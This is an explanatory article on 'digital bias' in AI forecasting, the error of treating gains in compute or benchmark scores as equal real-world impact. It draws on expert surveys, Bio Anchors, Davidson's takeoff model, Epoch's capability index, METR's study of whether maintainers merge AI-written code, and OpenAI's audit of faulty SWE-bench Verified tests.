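# Digital bias in AI forecasting: when compute or software performance is taken for real-world impact

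## What digital bias is and where it enters a forecast

Digital bias is the mistake of treating progress in computing power, software tests or simulation as equal progress in real-world results. The name is a descriptive label, not an established term. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from things that are easy to measure on a computer, such as how much computation went into a model and how well it did on a standard test or in a simulation. Readers tend to care about other things, such as jobs, medical care or economic growth.

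Small changes in what a forecast is about can move it by decades. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. They wanted to know when machines would outperform people at everything, and they asked in two ways. Some respondents had to say when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others had to say when machines could do the same for every occupation, a target that Grace and colleagues call full automation of labour. The answer for tasks came out at 2047 and the answer for occupations at 2116. (Summaries call these dates medians. More exactly, each is the year in which the pooled forecast reaches a 50% chance, after the researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the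 curves.)

The 69-year gap is odd. Occupations are more or less made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, told respondents to both questions to consider feasibility and not adoption, so the later date shouldn't include time for firms to adopt the technology. Different views between the two groups are also unlikely to explain the gap, because AI Impacts randomly assigned participants to one question or the other, according to its methods *FAQ*.

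Grace and colleagues say they do not know why answers to the tasks and occupations questions differ, but they offer some possible explanations. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have led them to give later dates. Some may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or counted adoption despite being told not to. Wording also affects forecasts of the same target. People asked for the year in which the chance would reach a given level put machines that can do every task 17 years away, compared with 34 years among those asked for the chance for a given year.

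AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the 1,580 respondents put the date for all tasks at 2042 and the date for all occupations at 2098. The gap between the two dates is now 56 years and still has no agreed explanation. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its names. The answers are also nearly two years old. AI Impacts advises readers to treat such dates as rough estimates.

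As the question is worded, 2047 and 2116 are both forecasts of what machines could do, so neither the 69 years between them nor the 56 can serve as an estimate of how long real-world effects lag behind. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) come close to reading the gap as that delay in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, when they write that the estimate for full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability.

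### The chain from compute to impact

Nearly every AI forecast uses three kinds of measurement. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model, though many writers, including Sarma and colleagues, also use the word more loosely for chips and data centres. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Sarma and colleagues cite a December 2025 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then new, at nearly five hours. The model therefore succeeds about half the time on test tasks that take a skilled person about five hours. This doesn't show that it can do five hours of the work in someone's ordinary day.

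Compute, benchmark scores (time horizons included) and simulated performance are all digital evidence: a laboratory can collect them without putting the system to real use. A field result is an outcome at the place where the work really happens, such as code merged, patients treated or revenue earned. Between the two lies a chain of steps:

compute → benchmark score → accepted work → output → adoption → impact

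Training a coding model with more compute generally makes it better, and Sarma and colleagues count this relationship among the few inputs to AI forecasting with real predictive value. The better model passes more of a benchmark's automatic tests. But a project's maintainers may still decline to merge code that passes, because they also care whether it is readable and fits the rest of the codebase (METR has studied such cases). In other fields, acceptance is less often a single decision. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, found that the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about one-third of requests. This shows that it takes a good deal of human work to turn a model's first answer into something a scientist would use. One-third is not a failure rate, though,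 because a follow-up may only mean that the person is thinking.

Accepted work then has to become output. If a programmer accepts twice as much code but spends the afternoon reviewing it, or if the code waits three weeks for a security check, the team may ship no more than before. Adoption, the share of people, firms or tasks that use the system, determines how far any gain in output spreads beyond one team. It depends on price, law and habit as well as on what the model can do, and users may let a model do much less than it can, a gap known as deployment overhang. The last step is impact, the change in an outcome people care about compared with what would have happened without the system. An AI system that reads every scan in a hospital has been fully adopted there, but it has no impact on health if the radiologists would have caught the same tumours.

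Digital bias can enter a forecast at any step in the chain from compute to real-world impact. The crudest form jumps from the first link to the last, as when someone argues that AI's contribution to the economy will grow tenfold because training compute has. Subtler forms skip one link. *Science at the Frontier* reports that 98% of surveyed scientists expect AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field, most often because research tasks will go faster. They may be right, but discoveries come much later in the chain than faster tasks, and a forecast needs separate evidence that one will lead to the other.

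Benchmark performance is closer to real-world impact in some fields than in others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies hold unmatched data on their own workflows. If that is right, a benchmark for AI research reflects real work more closely than a benchmark for nursing does, and forecasters should discount it less. They should still discount it somewhat. The same paper notes that success on benchmarks can fail to raise real productivity, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

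A forecast can also target a later link directly. Portfolio reports that experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring forecasting survey, expect generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. These are forecasts of adoption, so working-hours data can settle them without any conversion from test scores, but they don't estimate what the assistance is worth.

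### Two other ways to divide it

Sarma and colleagues use three stages: capability, deployment and societal transformation. Capability covers roughly the first two links of the chain, deployment the middle, and societal transformation the far end. They attribute much of the apparent disagreement about AI timelines to people having different stages in mind, though they add that substantial disagreement remains even when everyone uses the same definitions. This coarser division is useful for choosing which evidence to base a decision on. They argue that safety and security measures should follow developments in capability, judged by whether those capabilities alter existing risks, while workforce policy can respond to effects that have already appeared in the labour market. This seems right, and it means that digital evidence is sometimes the right kind to use, for example for someone who has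 to secure a power grid and should not wait for adoption statistics.

The weakness of using three stages is that "deployment" groups together most of the places where forecasts go wrong. A firm can be said to have deployed AI when it has only bought licences, when its staff use the tool daily, or when it produces more because of the tool.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people jump between four time scales of very different lengths. New research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and some take far longer. The first computational models of neurons appeared in 1943, the kind of artificial neuron used in today's networks became established in 1960, deep networks took over image labelling in 2012, and today's language models followed about a decade later. Hype moves much faster. Brooks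 saw no advertisements for "AI agents" on San Francisco buses in mid-2025, but soon afterwards almost every AI advertisement he saw on a bus was about them. Deployment at scale typically takes twenty years or more for software and longer for hardware. Brooks heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and today Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number compared with all the cars in the city. Reshaping the economy is the slowest, and has taken over fifty years of continuous deployment at scale in cases like electrification and container shipping.

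Brooks usefully distinguishes the release of new models from their rollout. Bursts of new models can arrive every six months while rollout takes decades. His estimates of how long rollout takes deserve less trust, because he supports them with a handful of cases that he picked and does not count the technologies that spread quickly. When a reader asked whether the cycles might be getting shorter, perhaps from twenty to fifty years down to ten, he replied that people had made the same mistake about each of his examples. That is a reasonable warning, but it is weak evidence about a product that reaches users through phones and computers they already own. A forecaster who assumes a twenty-year rollout because Unix took that long makes the opposite error to digital bias.

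*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the AI developer Anthropic, was designed to separate beliefs about how fast capabilities will improve from beliefs about how capabilities turn into economic effects. Among US adults, 39% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Many people evidently think AI could make such a discovery and still be unable to do their job, and a forecaster working from benchmarks might learn something from them. Anthropic's staff have higher expectations on both questions, with 91% expecting the discovery and over half expecting AI to be able to do 80% of their work. They work in a largely digital trade and use the tools heavily, so their view may be better informed about that trade but a worse guide to other people's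 work.

### Four errors

Digital bias produces four errors, and they call for different corrections.

An error of level means that the field result is lower than the score, as when a model passes 80% of the tests but users accept half of what it produces. An error of rate means that the field result grows more slowly. If the test result doubles every year and the field result doubles every two years, then after four years the first has grown sixteenfold and the second fourfold, so a correction that was accurate at the start is off by a factor of four. An error of timing means that the field result will reach the current score later, after firms have rewritten their procedures or a regulator has finished its review.

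While benchmark scores are climbing, it is hard to tell whether field results fall short of them by a fixed amount or follow them after a delay. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a benchmark score rises steadily from 40% to 90% at 10 points a year, and the field result is always 20 points lower. A field result that matched the score from two years earlier would produce the same data during the climb, so collecting more data from that period would not help. Once the score levels off at 90%, a delayed field result would catch up within two years, while one with a fixed gap would stay at 70%. Many benchmarks are now at or near their ceilings, so field data from the next few years could settle questions that data from the last few could not.

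A test has an error of coverage when it omits much of the work. Its score may be accurate for the tasks it includes but a poor measure of performance on the whole job. For example, Liao and colleagues found that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT, and they warn that gains in only some tasks may do little for scientific progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. If reading and writing took up 30% of a project's time (again an invented figure), an AI that did both instantly would shorten the project by at most 30%, however well it scored on them. The scientists in the study had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they are hardly typical, and the share of messages is not the share of working time, but neither limitation affects the bottleneck argument.

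The gap between tasks and occupations in the AI Impacts surveys may also arise partly because a list of tasks, which can be turned into a benchmark, leaves out some of what a job includes. This is speculation, but it fits Grace and colleagues' suggestion that thinking through particular jobs changed people's answers.

### Contamination, over-optimisation and hype

Other problems make AI look better than it is. Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers leak into a model's training data, so the model can recall what it should have worked out. Fresh questions of the same kind would expose this. Over-optimisation occurs when developers tune a model to the style of a particular test, so the score rises faster than the underlying skill. Fresh questions in the same style might not expose this, but a different test of the same skill should.

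Sarma and colleagues list contamination and optimisation pressure among the reasons why benchmarks degrade quickly, and propose questions that refresh monthly and test sets under strict access controls. These remedies would give forecasters better scores to reason from, but they don't address digital bias, which is an error in what a forecaster infers from a score. Even when a benchmark has secret questions and honest developers, and measures exactly what it was designed to measure, a forecaster can still wrongly assume that a 20-point rise in the score means a 20-point rise in work done. Sarma and colleagues also propose tracking real-world task performance over time, which does bear on digital bias.

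They also list saturation, which happens when models' scores reach the top of a benchmark and stop rising, often within two years of its release. A forecaster who watches only the flat score may make the opposite mistake and conclude that progress has stopped while the models are still getting more useful.

Digital bias differs from hype, which is exaggerated publicity and needs no measurement. Brooks, for example, recalls a trouser maker that advertised the nanotechnology in its product. Even careful people with accurate data and nothing to sell can show digital bias, so it persists in serious forecasts after the hype has gone.

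### A toy chain

Some invented numbers show how the links combine. Suppose an AI system passes 80% of the tests for a certain kind of office work. Professionals accept 60% of the work that passes. The tests cover 40% of the job, and 50% of firms use the system. The share of all the work in that occupation that the system does acceptably is then

0.80 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.096, or 9.6%.

A forecaster who looked only at the benchmark would have said 80%. The table changes some of the links and leaves the others alone.

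| Invented case | Tests passed | Passes accepted | Job covered | Firms using it | Share of work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 9.6% |
| Better test score | 95% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 11.4% |
| Perfect test score | 100% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 12.0% |
| Adoption doubles | 80% | 60% | 40% | 100% | 19.2% |
| Score stuck at 95%, better and broader work | 95% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 22.8% |

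Raising the test score from 80% to 95% would make headlines, but it would add only 1.8 percentage points to the result. Even a perfect score would bring the result to only 12%. The result is a product of several factors, so it grows in proportion to each one, and a score of 80% can grow by at most a quarter. Impact also depends on the other factors, so it can stall even as scores rise. Doubling adoption, by contrast, would double the result with no change in the model or its score.

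In the last row, the benchmark score is near its maximum and appears to show no progress, but professionals now accept 80% of the system's work, and it can handle more of the job. The share of work done is twice what it was in the row with the better test score. A sceptic who had applied last year's discount to this year's unchanged score would have forecast 11.4% and missed half of the effect.

The toy example assumes that the links are independent and that all firms have the same mix of work. In practice, an AI model that passes more tests will probably also have more of its work accepted, and firms that find it useful will adopt it first. The example also does not estimate impact. Doing 9.6% of an occupation's work is not the same as adding 9.6% to its output, since people may spend the time they save on checking, on other work or on nothing in particular. The example also starts with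 the test score, so it leaves out the first step in the chain, from compute to performance.

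## Checking what training compute can predict

A forecaster who starts from training compute must first use it to predict a test score. Forecasters usually do this with a scaling law, a formula that relates the size of a training run to how well the finished model predicts text.

### What a scaling law fits

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The training program scores each prediction by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The score is close to zero when that probability is high and rises as the probability falls. Researchers call the average score the loss, and they measure it on text that the model was not trained on.

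To fit a scaling law, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, measure the loss of each and look for a curve that runs through the results. The best-known curve comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The researchers estimate the other five quantities from their training runs. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Compute comes in because a training run takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. Each compute budget C has a best split between a larger model and more text, and developers who keep to that split get a simpler curve, with two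 constants k and γ to estimate:

L = E + k/C^γ

Take an invented example in which E is 1.7, γ is 0.15 and a model has a loss of 2.1. Ten times as much compute multiplies the avoidable part of the loss, 0.4, by about 0.71, so the loss falls to 1.98. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 1.90. The hundredfold increase in compute raises the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token from about 12% to about 15%.

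A forecaster can't derive a curve for test scores from a smooth curve for loss alone. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a test draws on only a small part of that range, so two models can have the same loss although one is much better at chemistry. Small differences in accuracy per step also become large differences on long tasks. If a task has twenty steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 12% of such tasks. At 95% per step it will finish 36%, and at 99%, 82%.

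Benchmark scores also change for reasons unrelated to the training run. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a benchmark result as a function of the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting method, the compute allowed per answer, the judging method and the date. Training compute affects only the model. A model's score can rise without retraining if testers let it reason for longer. The loss curve also contains no data on whether a customer would accept the answer.

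### How Bio Anchors and Davidson's model produce a date

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the most influential forecast of this kind, usually shortened to Bio Anchors. TAI is transformative AI. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers by Holden Karnofsky, defines it as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, divides Cotra's problem into two questions. How much compute would it take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and when could someone afford that much? If growth is steady, the rest is division:

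years to wait = log₁₀(compute required ÷ largest run today) ÷ yearly growth in effective compute, in powers of ten

Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result from half the operations, each operation provides twice as much effective compute.

Nobody knew how much compute transformative AI would require, so Cotra took several guesses from biology and averaged them, weighted by plausibility. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, retraces the calculation. The largest training run in 2020, for GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ operations. Some of Cotra's guesses started from the computing capacity of a human brain and varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. The most extreme guess, 10⁴⁵ operations, counted all the computation done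 by animal brains over the course of evolution. She then projected spending on training, the price of computation and algorithmic progress. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her best guess as an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Under her conservative and aggressive settings, the chance by 2036 ranged from 2% to 45%.

The brain anchors also required a guess about how inefficient the algorithms of 2020 were compared with a brain. Cotra guessed a factor of roughly 300, give or take a factor of ten, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whose comment appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, objects that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are a poor measure of the state of algorithms in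 2020. His objection seems right, though an error in this factor matters less than one might expect.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy published both Cotra's report and Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023). Davidson's model keeps Cotra's distribution for the compute required but lets AI speed up its own development. It calculates effective compute by multiplying software quality, operations per dollar and dollars spent on the largest training run, so their growth rates add up. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, but thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

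With human investment alone, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders of magnitude would take eight years. Accounting for bottlenecks more carefully lengthens this to about twelve years. Feeding the gains from partial automation back into software, chips and investment shortens it to about five. When Davidson varied the uncertain inputs at random, the median was about three years. His median year for AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors.

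### Where affordable compute becomes a transformative effect

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes Cotra's calculation as ending with a probability that the required compute will be attainable in a given year. Karnofsky writes in his summary that readers can roughly take her chart as the probability that someone will have developed transformative AI by that year. This reading goes from attainable compute to transformative effect without adding new evidence. Someone still has to carry out the training run successfully, and organisations have to use the result widely enough to change the world.

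Defenders of the method reply that compute is the bottleneck, because a company that can spend billions on one training run can also pay for data and researchers. This is a fair argument about building the system, but it doesn't cover what hospitals or factories do with the system afterwards.

Davidson is more explicit about the omission. He counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task when adapting the workflow would be profitable and organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. His model therefore estimates when automation becomes practical, and he lists the neglect of lags between developing and deploying AI among its limitations. The full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes how fast capabilities improve from how fast their effects on the world grow. Regulation could hold the effects back for decades after a burst of progress, but they could also grow faster than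 capabilities if firms adopt more advanced systems with less delay. Davidson considers the effects more important and harder to forecast, and his figures for them leave out various possible delays.

He did adjust for lags and some other limitations by eye. The simulation gives a 90% chance that the move from 20% to 100% of tasks takes no more than 12.5 years, and Davidson's own estimate stretches this to 20 years. His median stayed at three. No data from actual deployments entered the adjustment. (Later models such as GATE try to follow compute all the way to economic output.)

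Forecasters in the XPT, a tournament on existential risks, estimated the inputs to Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive. Their own timelines were longer than those the model produced from their estimates. They may have been allowing for steps the model leaves out, or they may just have distrusted the model.

### The input that was most wrong

Astral Codex Ten relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs Cotra and Davidson assumed with Epoch's projections and its figures for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, but they left out the growing length of training runs and greatly underestimated algorithmic progress.

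| Yearly growth | Forecast | Epoch's later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8-fold (3.6 ÷ 1.3) | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall. The forecast column fits Cotra's forecast better than Davidson's. In Davidson's summary, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, and software doubles roughly once a year.

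The division formula shows why the growth rate mattered. Suppose the required compute is twelve powers of ten away. At 3.6-fold annual growth the wait is about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it is about 12. Both models let growth slow down later, which pushed their dates further out. If the requirement is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one at the faster. Astral Codex Ten reports that dropping all the biological anchors except the most plausible one barely changes the result, although critics focused much of their effort on these strange anchors.

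Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress was the component she had "spent the least time thinking about". Her main source covered six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The compute needed to match the 2012 model, AlexNet, had halved about every 16 months, which is 1.7-fold progress a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because large groups of researchers can directly optimise for a narrow task with a simple benchmark. This was in effect a correction for digital bias, and it moved the forecast further from what happened. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy target with few improvements left to find, while progress on harder tasks was faster. Discounting benchmark progress therefore requires evidence that progress on the task being forecast is slower, as well as evidence of how much slower.

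The rate of algorithmic progress is still disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, all implying that the compute needed for a fixed performance falls about three- or fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025, by comparing the first model to reach each new level of capability with the later model that reached it using the least compute. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post replied that the result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute inefficiently, so later models could easily match them with less. The dispute matters for anyone who uses effective compute as an input. Researchers infer algorithmic progress from the compute needed to reach a given test score, so effective compute already incorporates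 benchmark results and their faults.

With Epoch's numbers, Crox's version of Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically all cognitive work. Astral Codex Ten finds that this matches current expectations, but that match doesn't test the date against events. Cotra's stated target was also transformative AI, which may come later than AGI. The data show that one of her inputs was badly wrong, but not yet which date is right.

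### Seven systems with both measurements

Another approach is to estimate the relation between compute and capability from the public record, without these models. Costa set out to build a forecast from that record but found too few overlapping measurements. The resulting audit, a single-author preprint, covers 62 systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events up to 12 August 2026. Costa chose the systems for their importance and for the intended analysis, so the percentages describe this sample, not all AI models.

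The record splits between closed systems and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download.

| | Compute estimate and METR time horizon | Compute estimate only | Time horizon only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed systems | 7 | 1 | 19 | 27 |
| Open-weight systems | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 |

Only seven systems have both measurements. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems in the sample have no compute figure, including all those released in 2026. The public therefore knows least about compute for the systems that matter most for a forecast of the frontier.

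The trend in training compute among open-weight systems may not hold for closed ones, because developers decide whether to disclose compute, and those who keep it secret may train their models differently. Using that trend to fill in missing compute figures could therefore distort a comparison between compute and time horizons. Estimating the missing figures from the models' performance would be worse, because compute would then match performance by construction.

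Even the seven complete pairs can give a misleading estimate of compute's effect, because they cluster in time and algorithms, data and the effort spent on each answer were also changing over that period. Suppose compute rose tenfold per generation and the time horizon rose fourfold (again, invented numbers). Fitting a line through the points would attribute the whole fourfold gain to compute. If better methods had supplied half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, compute alone would have only doubled the horizon. The line would then overestimate the horizon from a larger run with old methods and underestimate it from a run of the same size with better methods.

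Changes to the tests are another problem. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on two versions of its time-horizon test. On a logarithmic scale, the slope from the old version to the new was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old version corresponds to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series would mistake some of this difference in scale for progress. The estimate is rough, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from equal scaling would take about 31 systems measured on both versions.

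The evidence is also narrow, with 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results coming from METR's time-horizon programme. These measurements share tasks and methods, so a fault in either could affect all 52. Only four of the 71 results are from field experiments. A model fitted to this record would mostly reflect one family of software tasks and contain almost no information about the later links in the chain.

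### GPT-5 and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A model can be more capable than its predecessor despite using less training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has published no figure for either model. If that is right, ranking the two models by training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

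To compare their capabilities, one needs a measure that does not already assume a link with compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used no information about compute or release dates. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

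score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100% and passes through 50% when capability equals difficulty. Because the benchmarks overlap, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

GPT-4.5 comes out at 2.09 and GPT-5, in its high-effort setting, at 2.65. The best models had been improving by about 0.55 a year, so the difference equals about a year of normal progress. Its effect on a particular score depends on the test. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2.4 and slope 5, it would raise the score from 18% to 78%. If its difficulty were 1 instead, both models would score above 99%.

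The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5 at high effort reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4.5 does not, so some of the gain came from compute at the time of use. GPT-4.5 was also not the frontier, since OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 had already reached 2.28. The pair shows that training compute can put two successive models in the wrong order, but not that computing power has stopped mattering. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index grows almost twice as fast from April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Forecasters who looked only at the size of training runs would have had no obvious way to anticipate that change.

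The index reduces capability to a single number, which hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that uses images, than their overall capability implied. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. The index predicts METR's time horizons fairly well, but both are digital evidence, so their agreement cannot show that either one tracks real-world results.

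### What compute is good for

The case for compute is still strong. Where developers disclose enough, outsiders can estimate it in the same unit for models a decade apart. Benchmarks rarely allow this because they saturate. Compute also depends on decisions that people can see in advance, since companies plan data centres and order chips long before they train a model. Sarma and colleagues point out that compute trends follow from hardware economics and that the investment behind them reflects informed bets by people with money at risk. In Bio Anchors, Cotra more or less foresaw the data-centre building boom when much of the field doubted that scale would matter so much.

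Compute has also tracked capability over long periods. Benchmark scores tend to follow a rough S-curve as compute grows, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the scaling laws have mostly held since 2020. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends Cotra's method as a way to limit the plausible dates. This more modest use is better, provided the limits allow for errors in the growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Bio Anchors for entering its price and efficiency trends as single fixed values, which made the result look more certain than it was. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model assigned less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median.

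Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test compute-based models against outcomes as evidence comes in, as climate and economic modellers do. The record so far suggests that the weight compute deserves depends on what is being forecast. It deserves a good deal of weight in a forecast of how large training runs will be in three years, and some weight in a forecast of what models will be able to do over a decade. Recent test results are a better guide to the difference between this year's model and next year's. A compute trend can't support any estimate of the share of a firm's work that AI will take over without separate evidence on acceptance, output and adoption.

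## Checking whether a passed benchmark is usable work

Acceptance is the next step after the benchmark score in the chain from compute to impact, and software has some of the best data on it. A programmer who wants to change a shared codebase submits a set of proposed edits, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

Much of the evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives a codebase and a description of a fault, writes a fix without seeing the tests, and passes if every test succeeds. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that about 90% of the problems would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that nearly half come from the web framework Django. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that a model can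 do a narrow kind of work, mostly small, well-described repairs to famous codebases.

### What maintainers accept

In March 2026 METR published a study of whether maintainers would merge code that passes these tests. Four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written to address 95 issues. The oldest model was from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was from September 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

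Maintainers' decisions are noisy, because two competent people can disagree about the same code. To measure the noise, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged in the past. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of

34% ÷ 68% = 50%

Maintainers accept the model's changes half as often as they accept human changes that had previously been merged.

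After this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 30 points. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests about 58% of the time and had about 23% of its changes accepted, or 33% after adjustment.

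The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI code as often as good human code, and that they never accept bad code. If they sometimes do accept bad code, the adjusted score is too high. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A rough calculation puts the true baseline between 55% and 81%, which would turn the 34% in the example into between 62% and 42%. Even with a baseline of 55%, which favours the models most, the average gap would still be about 16 points.

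Some rejections were about style, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were more serious because the change passed the tests but broke something else or did not fix the fault. METR also tried a looser standard, counting any change that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so fussy maintainers can't explain most of the gap.

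METR's study is good evidence that test scores overstate how much work is usable, but weak evidence that the gap is growing. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error is 5.5, so the true difference could be zero. When METR counted only models that led the benchmark on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the acceptance rate rose faster than test scores.

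METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The review was also somewhat artificial. Maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human changes. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient because projects normally require tests. The newest model in the study is now about a year old. The study's 24-point gap describes first drafts by models from 2024 and 2025, so subtracting it from a score set in late 2026 is not a reliable correction. METR adds that the gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI slowed down experienced developers in its early-2025 trial.

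### Tests that reject correct code

Benchmark scores can also be too low. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit titled *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It covered the 138 problems in the benchmark that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

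In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accept only one way of writing the solution. The tests for one problem from the project pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description doesn't mention, so a programmer who fixes the fault but gives the function another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the description omits. The description of one problem from the mathematics library sympy covers one fault, but the tests cover three because the original programmer fixed all three at once.

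The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem, but had no inside knowledge of the faulty ones, would score about 84%. OpenAI notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. Progress may have slowed just because models were running out of fair problems. Outside reviewers had also underestimated the faults, with Brand and Denain estimating in 2025 that 5% to 10% of the problems were invalid.

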